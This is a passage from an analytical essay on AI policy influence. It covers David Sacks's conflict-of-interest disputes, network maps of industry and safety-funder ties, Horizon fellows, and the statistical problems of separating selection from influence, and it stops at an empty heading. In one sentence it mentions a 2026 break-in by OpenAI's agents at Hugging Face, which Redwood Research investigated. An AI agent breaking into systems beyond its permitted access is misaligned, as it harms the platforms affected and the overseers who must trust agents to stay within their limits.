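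Sacks and his critics also disagree about what the Office of Government Ethics did. Sacks said on his podcast that the office approved the waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments, Michigan Public reported. But his spokeswoman told the Times that the office had decided he should sell stakes in some types of AI company and could keep others. According to the crypto waiver, as quoted in Warren's letter, the decision belonged to the agency, here the White House, which only had to consult the ethics office. Trump had fired the office's director about a month before Warrington signed the crypto waiver.

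The spokeswoman's version fits the documents better. An official needs a waiver only when a matter could affect his finances, so the waivers make much more sense if the conflicts were small than if there were none.

### The case against Sacks and his reply

Critics argue that Sacks used his post to help his friends and himself. The Times reported that he brought technology executives into the White House and worked to remove limits on chip exports. It also reported that he joined Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in a July 2025 Oval Office meeting where Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell chips to China. Analysts estimated that the Emirates deal alone could bring Nvidia as much as $200 billion. Kathleen Clark, the ethics expert who called the waivers a sham, compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance.

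The Times also found policies that could have helped particular companies he had invested in:

- The AI Action Plan promoted autonomous drones for the military, and Sacks had stakes in Anduril and two other defence start-ups. In September 2025, Anduril announced a $159 million Army contract for night vision goggles. The company replied that its work with the Army began before the plan.
- Sacks promoted the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency meant to keep a constant price. Craft owned 7.8% of BitGo, which serves stablecoin issuers, and the stake was worth more than $130 million at BitGo's 2023 valuation. His spokeswoman said the act contained no specific benefit for BitGo.
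- Two start-ups that Craft had backed, Vultron and Glue, announced new funding while he was in office. Vultron's chief executive and Sacks's spokeswoman said the money had been agreed before he joined the government.

BitGo is the strongest of these examples because the act created rules for a market in which the company already sold services, and BitGo immediately advertised the fit. But the act benefited the whole stablecoin industry, and Congress passed it. The Anduril and start-up examples are weaker because the relationships they depend on seem to predate his appointment.

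His podcast, *All-In*, raised a more direct question of private gain. Sacks first planned for the podcast to host the administration's July 2025 AI summit, and it asked potential sponsors for $1 million each for access to a private reception and other events. Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, had a co-host added to the summit. The organisers came from the Hill and Valley Forum, a conference that Helberg co-founded. Sacks's spokeswoman said that the podcast lost money on the summit and that the reception never took place.

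Sacks's main reply is that he obeyed the rules and lost money by doing so. *It's good business to be the U.S. AI and crypto czar* (Nusca, 2025) summarises his side as saying that he sold his stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI to take an unpaid job. The White House said that he had sold, or begun to sell, over 99% of his holdings in companies that might pose a conflict of interest.

That percentage is compatible with the Times's count of 449 investments. Someone with $100 million in three large AI companies and $1 million spread over 449 start-ups could sell the three large stakes, which are just over 99% of the money, and still have 449 investments. The White House may also have excluded software companies that it didn't regard as conflicts. Without the values and the dates of sale, outsiders can't tell how much he stood to gain on the day of any particular decision.

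Sacks's relationship with Huang fits badly with the idea that old ties explain his policies. The two had not met before Sacks joined the administration, and an Nvidia spokeswoman told the Times that the company's main contact on foreign chip sales was the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. A network built from past jobs would contain no tie between Sacks and Nvidia in January 2025, though they were allies by summer. Selection plausibly explains the alliance, since two people who already wanted to export more chips would have had good reason to work together.

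Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, told the Times that Sacks was a quintessential example of ethical conflicts, but he told NPR that his "bigger problem" was Sacks's judgement. If Sacks sold all his investments, that would address only the complaint about conflicts.

### The 130-day limit and Craft's later ties

Critics also suspected that Sacks had exceeded the 130-day limit for special government employees. In its 2025 letter, Senator Warren's office calculated that someone working every business day since the inauguration would have reached 130 days on 25 July. Craft said Sacks split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit.

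A half-time schedule could just fit within the 130-day limit, since a year has about 250 working days excluding federal holidays, and half of that is 125. But any day with more than trivial government work counts, wherever the official does it and whether or not he is paid. A few phone calls about policy on each day he spent in Silicon Valley would have put him over the limit. The Revolving Door Project objects that he stayed in the post "well over 130 days after his appointment", but that alone doesn't show he worked too many days, because the law counts days worked, not days elapsed.

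After David Sacks left the adviser's post in March 2026, a new tie appeared through his venture capital firm, Craft. *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) describes a Utah company filing for Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns against AI regulation. Two of the group's three directors were Craft's president, Mark Woolway, and its chief operating officer, Brian Murray. Because Sacks still co-chaired PCAST, their roles created an investor-level tie between a White House council and an advocacy group.

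Craft replied that it does not fund or take part in the group, and that employees may join non-profit boards in a personal capacity. The filing omits the group's public leader, Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff and the group's most obvious link to the government. The tie may not matter much. The group promised in March to spend $100 million on the midterm elections, but the political committee it set up closed without raising or spending anything.

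The positions of Sacks and the largest AI companies have also diverged. In the autumn of 2026, he strongly opposed their calls for the government to coordinate a slowdown, warning that such coordination would lead to regulatory capture. Treating "the AI industry" as one interest would hide this disagreement.

### Four attempts to map the field

Individual cases can't show how dense the whole network is. Four projects have tried to collect the ties more systematically. *The Authoritarian Stack* (Bria, 2025) maps the firms, funds and politicians that Bria believes are turning state functions into private platforms. The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists people who left the Biden administration for AI companies. The other two are the personnel graph in *Pathways to AGI* and Birhane and colleagues' study of news coverage.

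| Project | What it covers | How entries got in | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bria | US technology firms, investors and political actors | Links to a network around Thiel, Andreessen, Musk and Palantir's Alex Karp | 245 actors, thousands of connections, $45 billion in financial flows |
| Revolving Door Project | Former senior Biden officials | Searches for those now at AI companies | Over 100 people |
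| Birhane and colleagues | News articles on AI regulation | 25 that researchers had shared, 75 from a systematic search of Reuters | 249 instances of capture mechanisms, ten of them the revolving door |
| *Pathways to AGI* | Leaders of AI developers | Key leadership roles | About 60 people and 40 organisations |

Bria and the Revolving Door Project included actors because they had a tie, which makes the network look dense whatever the wider field is like. Bria's 245 actors form 29,890 possible pairs. If her thousands of connections joined 3,000 separate pairs, the density would be about 0.10, but that figure would mean little because she looked for actors who belonged to the network. A researcher could test her claim by starting from a neutral list, such as the 245 largest technology contractors to the US government, and counting how many have ties to Thiel's circle.

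The search for Biden officials has a similar flaw, a missing denominator. A president fills about 4,000 political posts. If 100 of 4,000 people joined AI companies, the share is 2.5%. If the right comparison is 1,000 senior officials, it is 10%. Whether either share is high or low depends on how many went to banks, law firms and universities, but the tracker's researchers looked only for people who had gone into AI.

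The Revolving Door Project defines AI companies broadly, including cloud computing giants, chip makers, investment firms and consultancies with AI clients. Its list of officials who moved to AI companies could therefore include someone Amazon hired to work on delivery rules. The Project acknowledges that the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed out some officials who had planned to stay. Their moves may reflect a lack of government jobs as well as the appeal of AI companies.

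The direction of movement between government and industry depends partly on the election cycle. After an election, the losing party's officials need new jobs, while the winning party brings in people from outside. A tracker of Biden officials in 2026 will therefore show people entering industry, and a list of Trump's advisers will show people coming from it. To find out whether the parties differ, researchers would have to follow both groups over the same stages, for instance from five years before each administration to two years after it.

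In Birhane and colleagues' study, the revolving door appears in six of the 25 articles that researchers had picked (24%) and four of the 75 from Reuters (5%). If those ten articles were scattered at random among the 100, six or more would land in the smaller set only about 1.4% of the time. The gap almost certainly reflects how the articles were chosen, since people who share news of capture with one another tend to share striking cases.

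The Reuters figure isn't neutral either. The team kept only articles with certain words in the title, such as "OpenAI", "Musk", "CEO" or "regulat", so news of a little-known official's new job could easily drop out. Coding was also difficult, even with shared definitions. Each article had two annotators, whose labels at first matched exactly on only 21 articles and had no mechanism in common on 35. The annotators negotiated the final labels, and a different pair might have settled on others.

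*Pathways to AGI* avoids part of this problem by recording named people and dated moves, which others can check. But its graph links people and organisations through employment, research collaboration and investment. Its largest nodes are those with the most ties of any kind, so the size of OpenAI's node doesn't show how many people it hired or lost. The graph also covers the leaders of AI companies but doesn't systematically list officials, so it can't show how close those leaders are to government.

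Fletcher and Khan's graph contains some useful evidence on how policy and safety staff move between AI companies. Jack Clark, who led policy at OpenAI, left with the group that founded Anthropic. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, later joined Anthropic too. Fletcher and Khan conclude that safety researchers who leave OpenAI tend to go to Anthropic or to new companies. If so, an official who consults former OpenAI staff on safety may often be hearing from someone who works for a competitor.

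The people behind the projects also have views about what the ties mean. The FES Future of Work programme, which paid for Bria's study and used the findings to lobby ministries in Berlin, belongs to a foundation close to Germany's Social Democrats. Bria herself started EuroStack, an initiative for European digital infrastructure that the programme recommends as a response. This probably influenced which connections her team looked for, though it doesn't make them false, and critics can check them in her open dataset. The dataset changes over time, so totals should be cited with a date. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *The Authoritarian Stack* entry puts it at over 250 actors.

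The four maps overlap too much to count as four independent pieces of evidence. Musk and Andreessen, for example, are central to Bria's network and also have profiles in the Revolving Door Project's list of Trump's AI circle. Still, the maps and the individual cases together leave little doubt that many people, including officials of both US parties, have moved between AI companies, their investors and government.

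### Is AI unusual?

None of the four projects measured another industry in the same way, so they can't show whether AI policy has more concentrated ties than finance, defence or drugs. Famous examples are as easy to find in those industries as in AI, which is a reason not to base a comparison on them. Lloyd Austin went from the board of the weapons maker Raytheon to run the Defense Department in 2021. Scott Gottlieb joined Pfizer's board within months of leaving the Food and Drug Administration in 2019. Three Treasury secretaries since 1995 had worked at Goldman Sachs.

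Raw totals would also be misleading. Defence companies have hired officials for decades and employ far more people than AI start-ups, so a longer list of former officials wouldn't prove that they have closer ties to government. A fair comparison would use the same rule in every industry for deciding whom to count. For example, researchers could list everyone who served on the main federal advisory bodies for AI, banking, weapons and medicines over the same ten years, and record their employers and investments for the five years before and after they served.

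Even then, an industry with few large employers would tend to produce concentrated ties. Let *H*₀ be the Herfindahl index of the industry's workforce, calculated from each company's share of the qualified people. If a government picks *n* of those people at random, the expected index of the officials' former employers is

*E*[*H*] = 1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*H*₀

If three AI companies each employ a fifth of the qualified people and hundreds of small firms employ the rest, *H*₀, the concentration index for that pool, is about 3 × 0.2² = 0.12. Five officials chosen at random from the pool then have an expected index of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.12 ≈ 0.30. In an industry where *H*₀ is 0.01, their expected index is about 0.21. Neither result involves government favouritism, because the officials are chosen at random.

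The gap between the observed index and this expected value would be more informative than the index itself. Estimating the gap for AI requires knowing who was qualified for the posts, which depends on whether academics, lawyers and safety researchers count. The four maps help little with this because they largely leave out the universities, non-profit groups and foundations where many of those people work.

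## Do AI safety funders form a concentrated network of their own?

The foundations and non-profit groups missing from those four maps fund much of the work on stricter rules for advanced AI. The largest funder is Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), but most of the events below took place under the old one.

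Many people in this network have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to a 2009 pledge to give away at least 10% of one's income. Many of the movement's followers work at AI companies or on AI safety because they think AI could destroy humanity.

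### Grants and fellows

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) is a Politico investigation of the network, published in October 2023. The table combines its figures with two later entries from Open Philanthropy's grant pages, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* and one other.

| Recipient | What it is | Open Philanthropy grants |
|---|---|---|
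| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Think tank at Georgetown University | $55 million before its 2019 launch, $42 million in 2021 |
| RAND | Large research organisation that advises government | $5.5 million, $10 million and $10.5 million in 2023, $2.5 million in 2024 |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Non-profit that places technology fellows in government and think tanks | Nearly $3 million in 2022 |
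| Center for AI Safety | Non-profit that organised a 2023 letter on the risk of extinction from AI | $5.2 million in 2022 |
| OpenAI | AI company | $30 million in 2017 |

The recipients depend on this money to very different degrees. It made up nearly all of CSET's funding. RAND's four grants total $28.5 million, which is small compared with its annual revenue of several hundred million dollars, but its president, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend the money.

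Horizon trains its fellows, helps them find a host office and pays them for a year or two. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay people who work temporarily in Congress or federal agencies. When Bordelon wrote, each of Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation had a Horizon fellow in his office working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI companies, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments.

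### The charges and the replies

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Politico that the fellowships were a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and the fellows might help write AI laws. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, worried that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. She also expected licensing to protect the few companies that could afford to comply.

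Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the organisation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. He argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare small ones. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices.

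Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The same document welcomed ideological diversity. The phrase about shared interests can attract like-minded applicants even if nobody screens them later, so it is better evidence of selection than of influence.

Bordelon has strong evidence of where the fellows worked but little evidence of what they changed. He didn't trace any passage of a bill to a fellow. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said that senior aides supervised its fellow, and Senator Todd Young's office said that its fellow did little work on AI. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow had worked on licensing.

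The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported in late 2025 that Horizon had placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices. A source close to the institute said that fellows disagreed about effective altruism, and some had published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments.

Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE* page, which compiles grant data, lists $240,000 from Horizon to TechCongress and $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Horizon's defenders had cited both as other groups that pay for congressional fellows, but the grants mean the three programmes aren't fully separate.

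Horizon and TechCongress are also hard to compare by how many fellows stay in policy work. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a donor adviser's review, reports that every Horizon fellow who had finished was still in policy or public service. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) uses a much narrower measure, reporting that 30 of its 130 fellows (23%) became full-time congressional staff.

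### The same measures, applied to the funders

The affiliation network below covers five people in October 2023. It counts Moskovitz's funding of Open Philanthropy as a role. Asana is his software company.

| | Open Philanthropy | RAND | Horizon | Anthropic | OpenAI | Asana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Luke Muehlhauser | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Jason Matheny | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
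| Tasha McCauley | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Adam D'Angelo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Muehlhauser ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance and sat on Anthropic's board. Matheny was one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company. The table includes his Horizon board seat on the assumption that he already held it a year before Senator Ted Cruz reported it.

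Seven of the 15 possible pairs of organisations share a person, a density of 0.47. In the PCAST example, five of the ten possible pairs did, a density of 0.5. Both figures depend heavily on a single person or organisation. Without Matheny, the density here falls to 0.27 and Horizon has no ties. Without PCAST, the four companies have one of six possible ties, a density of 0.17. Like Bria's map, both tables include only organisations picked for their connections.

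AI safety funding is more concentrated than the posts. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 AI safety grants at $409 million, about 72% of the $566 million total for the funders in its table. The Herfindahl index by funder is 0.54, equivalent to fewer than two funders of equal size. Under Manifund's forecasts for 2026, the index falls to 0.33, partly because the OpenAI Foundation plans to give $250 million. These totals include technical research as well as policy work.

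Campaign money opposing AI regulation is at least as concentrated. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that a political committee opposed to AI regulation started with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. If those three gave all of it, the index is at least 0.33. By October 2026 the committee had reported a quarter without new donations, and committees that favour safety rules had become a major source of campaign money.

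Horizon's own funding is harder to score. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* page lists $30.1 million from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. The largest were Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures ($11.8 million), the National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million) and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation ($6.5 million). The last two pass on money for donors whom the public often can't identify. The index is about 0.26 if the three are independent, but it would be about 0.74 if Moskovitz and Tuna supplied the money from all three.

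### Grants instead of equity

Unlike investments, grants bring no financial return. People in the safety network mostly share a belief that advanced AI is dangerous, and that belief can shape policy just as a profit motive can.

Some of the funders have money in AI. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and told Politico that any returns would go to his philanthropic work. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025. The transfer removes most of his personal gain, but the charity would still have more to give if Anthropic's value rises.

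Safety grants are likely to become more closely tied to AI company valuations. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next wave of grants depends on AI companies listing their shares. Current recipients include Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

Positions on licensing help distinguish the two motives. Matheny recommended licensing to Congress in 2023, and Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, said he had sent a detailed proposal to about 40 congressional staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI also supported it. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to Open Philanthropy, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". If the network had been working for Anthropic's profits, its best-known members would probably not have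 promoted a policy that Clark publicly opposed.

### Did the network steer the 2023 executive order?

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. On 1 July 2024, Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the National Science Foundation about who had carried out the order. He observed that agencies had completed all of its 180-day tasks after hiring only 150 people for AI work (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He suspected that outside organisations had supplied the rest of the labour, and named Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as funders.

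Cruz had no list of such people to cite. Agencies don't have to report these assignments to the government's personnel office, which affects anyone who studies either network. The programme also extends far beyond AI policy, and the National Science Foundation alone sought money to support 1,630 such positions.

Cruz made a more specific charge in a September letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) also published. He cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section on safety. He added that the order included all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate panel six weeks earlier. RAND said it had provided only initial recommendations for some provisions, and a spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order.

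The drafts are better evidence than the six matches, because the order contained over 100 actions and many ideas then popular in Washington would have appeared in it anyway. If each of Alstott's six recommendations had an independent 80% chance of appearing, all six would appear about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). At 50% each, the figure falls below 2%. A researcher could estimate this chance by checking what share of recommendations from unconnected witnesses also appeared.

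Matheny told RAND staff in October 2023 that their analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming White House action, according to the Washington Examiner. As RAND's president, he had reason to exaggerate its impact, but his claim and the drafts together make it likely that RAND shaped some of the text.

It is much less clear that the order would have been very different without RAND. The White House had already obtained promises on safety testing from leading AI companies that July. Safety was one of the order's eight principles, and the rest covered matters such as workers, civil rights and competition. Omidyar Network, a funder separate from Open Philanthropy, praised the order as "appropriately ambitious" in *Biden Administration made two announcements on AI* (2023). The order did not include licensing, which several of the network's members had promoted, though a president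 would probably need Congress for that.

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that his administration called the order's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome". Policy therefore moved away from the network's wishes after its allies left. This fits the influence and selection accounts equally well, because the allies left when a president with different views took office.

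The next change in policy is harder to explain by personnel. According to Encode, an advocacy group that supports AI rules, the White House considered requiring tests before companies could release new models in 2026, as officials met companies about Anthropic's Mythos and its cybersecurity risks. Trump then signed an order creating a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes the order as a continuation of voluntary regulation. An administration hostile to effective altruism had moved back toward testing, probably because the models had become more dangerous.

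### Did it steer the chip export rules?

The case for influence over chip exports centres on Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny recruited to the White House from Georgetown's CSET. Semafor called him one of the "key architects" of the Biden administration's limits on selling advanced chips to China. Documents the Washington Examiner obtained under freedom of information law show that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the federal government reimbursed it every month. He therefore kept a tie to CSET, but the funder did not cover his pay as Horizon covers its fellows'.

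Buchanan replied that he had followed the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also noted that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner itself pointed out that donors often support people who already agree with them, in which case the grants didn't create his views.

Many others wanted the same policy. National security officials worried about China's military, and the first Trump administration had already restricted the Chinese technology company Huawei. In 2025, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office wouldn't say whether the fellow had worked on it. The Senate added the bill to its annual defence legislation, but the final version left it out.

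Anthropic urged Trump to keep the export controls, so on this issue the company's interests matched the network's beliefs. Trump's administration rescinded Biden's last and broadest chip rule in May 2025, and that July he agreed to let Nvidia sell some chips to China. Earlier restrictions on the most advanced chips remained after the officials who wrote them had left, which suggests that the controls had support well beyond the network.

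### Measuring only one's opponents

Recent accounts of the safety network mostly come from its critics. Fortune (2025) reported that the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt had documented hundreds of groups that favour strict AI rules, and traced much of their funding to Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and a few other donors. David Sacks called the funding "propaganda money". His evidence was a survey in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. A survey taken at one time can't show that grants caused this gap, because the two countries also differ in news media, politics and experience of AI.

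The attacks intensified in the autumn of 2026. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) linked several groups' warnings to Anthropic's backers. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleged a premeditated campaign for a government-mandated AI slowdown. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism."

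A list of groups chosen because they share donors will also look concentrated. Researchers can avoid this by setting the rule for inclusion before they know whom it will cover. Cruz came close to this in his letter to the National Science Foundation, where he asked for the names of special government employees as well as outside fellows. The same request to the White House a year later would have covered Sacks, who was a special government employee there.

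Some people belong to both networks under any reasonable rule. Schmidt is a venture capitalist whose philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, gave about $10 million for AI safety in 2025. Counting him in only one network would understate either the safety network's ties to industry or the investors' ties to philanthropy.

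## Why is it hard to tell whether a tie changed a policy?

Officials in both networks often make decisions that their contacts like. Selection alone could produce that pattern, and a made-up example shows how large a gap it can create between officials with and without ties.

### Selection in numbers

Suppose 60% of officials with ties to AI companies already favoured light rules before they took office, compared with 30% of officials without ties. Officials who favour light rules choose them 80% of the time, and other officials choose them 40% of the time, whether or not they have a tie. Tied officials then choose light rules in

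0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64

of their decisions, and untied officials in

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52

The gap is 12 points, even though the tie changes nobody's decision. A researcher who knew each official's earlier view could compare officials who started out in agreement, and the gap would disappear. But researchers have to infer earlier views from speeches, articles or donations, and they will get some wrong. The last two rows show the result if they misclassify a fifth of each camp.

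| Officials compared | Tied, choosing light rules | Untied, choosing light rules | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 64% | 52% | 12 |
| Those who really favoured light rules | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Those who really did not | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Those the researcher thinks favoured light rules | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| Those the researcher thinks did not | 51% | 44% | 7 |

Controlling for a poor measure of officials' views removes well under half of the gap. Among officials the researcher labels as supporters of light rules, 86% of those with ties really are supporters, compared with 63% of those without.

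Selection can also hide a real effect. If tied officials started out 12 percentage points less likely than untied officials to choose light rules, and their ties made them 12 points more likely, both groups would choose light rules at the same rate. Selection matters for the safety network too. Fellows who applied to work in Congress because they feared a catastrophe would support strict rules more often than other staff, even if their funders never influenced them.

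### Like-minded people form ties

A decision in May 2026 illustrates several other obstacles. President Trump was due to sign an executive order under which AI developers could choose to give the government access to their most powerful models before release. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) discusses reports that David Sacks, who had left his post as White House adviser in March, phoned Trump that morning to object.

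The industry's campaign appears to have influenced Trump, but he might have cancelled the order anyway. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said the main reason was that he "just hates regulation". Semafor reported that the campaign worked because it appealed to officials who already wanted to speed up AI, including some at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

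Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, explain why it is hard to separate homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties, from contagion, influence that passes along those ties. Suppose an investor and an official are friends, and nobody has recorded whether either of them distrusts regulators. The investor's past opposition to a rule suggests that he does. People who distrust regulators tend to befriend one another, so the official is likely to distrust them too, and that distrust would affect her later decisions. The investor's past position therefore predicts her decision even if they never discuss policy.

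Shalizi and Thomas prove that a process with influence and a process without it can produce identical data. A larger sample doesn't help, and neither does controlling for the official's past decisions or assuming that all relationships are linear.

Two friends might both jump off a bridge because it is collapsing, even if neither influenced the other. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) covers this problem under the name environmental confounding. Anthropic's model Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, may have created the same problem in 2026. If officials and their friends in the industry both became more worried about cyberattacks that spring, they may simply have learned about the same model.

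When people with the same background influence one another, their background can also look like the cause of their views. Shalizi and Thomas simulated people who each had a fixed trait, mostly knew others with the same trait, and started with a choice made by coin flip. Each person then repeatedly copied a randomly chosen acquaintance. The choice soon became associated with the trait, and during a single run the association reversed. In the same way, former AI company staff might come to oppose testing because they copy one another, even if nothing about their old jobs gave them a reason to oppose it.

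Measuring the hidden trait would solve the problem, provided the measure captured everything that links the trait either to people's ties or to their decisions. Shalizi and Thomas also suggest working out how large a gap between tied and untied officials likeness alone could produce. In the example above, the gap would be largest if every tied official favoured light rules and no untied official did. Tied officials would then choose light rules 80% of the time and untied ones 40%. If those rates are right, an observed gap of more than 40 percentage points would mean the tie had some effect.

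### Influence in both directions

Colleagues influence one another, which creates a problem of its own. The economist Charles Manski named it the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). Let *y* be an official's support for light rules, *z* the official's own leaning on arrival, and *m* the average support in the office. A simple model is

*y* = *βm* + *γz*

where *β* measures the influence of colleagues and *γ* the weight of the official's own leaning. If a president has filled the office with people who all have the same leaning, everyone's support is the same, so *m* = *y* and

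*y* = *γz*/(1 − *β*)

With *β* = 0 and *γ* = 1, officials ignore their colleagues and *y* = *z*. With *β* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.5, they give their colleagues as much weight as their own leaning, and *y* again equals *z*. The data would be the same in both cases, but bringing in a few outsiders would change the existing officials' minds only in the second.

Even with many offices, researchers also can't recover *β* if the average leaning is the same in every office, because the offices would then all behave alike. They need leanings to vary both within and between offices. They also need to know whose opinions each official takes into account, so the boundary rule of a network study is important here too.

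Manski (1991) named three sources of evidence on social influence: experiments that assign people to groups at random, people's own statements about why they acted, and records of what they did. An experiment isn't feasible here because no president will assign investors to the White House at random. Statements are available for the May order, but they conflict. The Washington Post reported that calls from Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had persuaded Trump not to sign. In *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Pigman (2026) reports that Musk and Meta both said the conversations with Trump took place only after he had decided. Phone records could resolve that dispute, since a call made after a decision can't have caused it.

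### Expertise and courtship

A former AI company employee brings both contacts and knowledge into government. Suppose such a person advises that the draft order's review period of up to 90 days is too long. The advice might be a favour to an old employer, or it might be sound. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, thought it was an open question whether the government's testing centre could review every model in that time. They noted that companies had released six models in one recent three-month period.

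Evidence from utility regulation suggests that keeping out ties can also keep out knowledge. Law and Long (2011), in *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners*, found that commissioners had less expertise in states that restricted the jobs they could take after leaving office. To separate the effect of a tie from the effect of knowledge, a researcher would need to compare officials who have industry contacts with officials who know as much about AI but have none, or find a change that ends a contact without affecting what the official knows.

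Companies also seek out officials who already have power, so the power may cause the tie. According to reports summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg pitched an AI accord to Trump in autumn 2026 at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. Drafting the accord is much better evidence of influence than attending the dinner. Company heads would seek out a president whether or not he listened to them, so a network map drawn from guest lists would put him at the centre either way.

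One remedy is to count only ties that existed before the official took the post, but this would miss relationships formed in office, such as the one between Sacks and Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

### Rules for everyone, and rules that nobody wrote

Researchers often look for favours by comparing firms that have a tie with firms that don't. This works for a contract, which one firm wins, but it fails for a general rule. The May order covered every developer of the most powerful models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which supported it according to Fortune (2026). When the order collapsed, none of them got the new review process. If a tie shortens a review by 60 days for the whole industry, the difference between tied and untied firms is zero, even though the tie changed the policy.

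Researchers could instead compare countries, states or periods, but they would have far fewer cases. A company may also follow one state's rule everywhere, so the rule affects states that don't have it.

The May order is unusual because someone leaked the draft. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes another draft, which would have set up a self-regulatory body for the companies that make the most advanced models. Officials may have dropped other ideas before anyone wrote them down. Suppose officials think of 20 strict rules, and well-connected advisers talk them out of eight before anyone writes a draft. If the president signs the other 12, the written record will show a 100% success rate for strict proposals, when the true rate was 60%.

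### Comparing changes instead of levels

Several research designs help with these problems, and each relies on an assumption that the researcher has to defend. The most common is difference-in-differences, which takes the change in an affected group and subtracts the change over the same period in an unaffected one. Suppose a ministry adopts 40% of AI companies' requests before an official with industry ties arrives and 55% afterwards. A similar ministry with no such official goes from 42% to 50%. The estimated effect is

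(55 − 40) − (50 − 42) = 7 points

Lasting differences between the ministries cancel out, as do changes that affect both equally, such as the release of a powerful new model. The assumption is that without the appointment both ministries would have changed by the same amount. This assumption fails if a new minister wanted lighter rules and picked the official for that reason. Spillovers also cause errors. If the official influenced the second ministry and caused four points of its eight-point change, the true effect is 15 − 4 = 11 points and the estimate is too low.

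### Sudden exits and day limits

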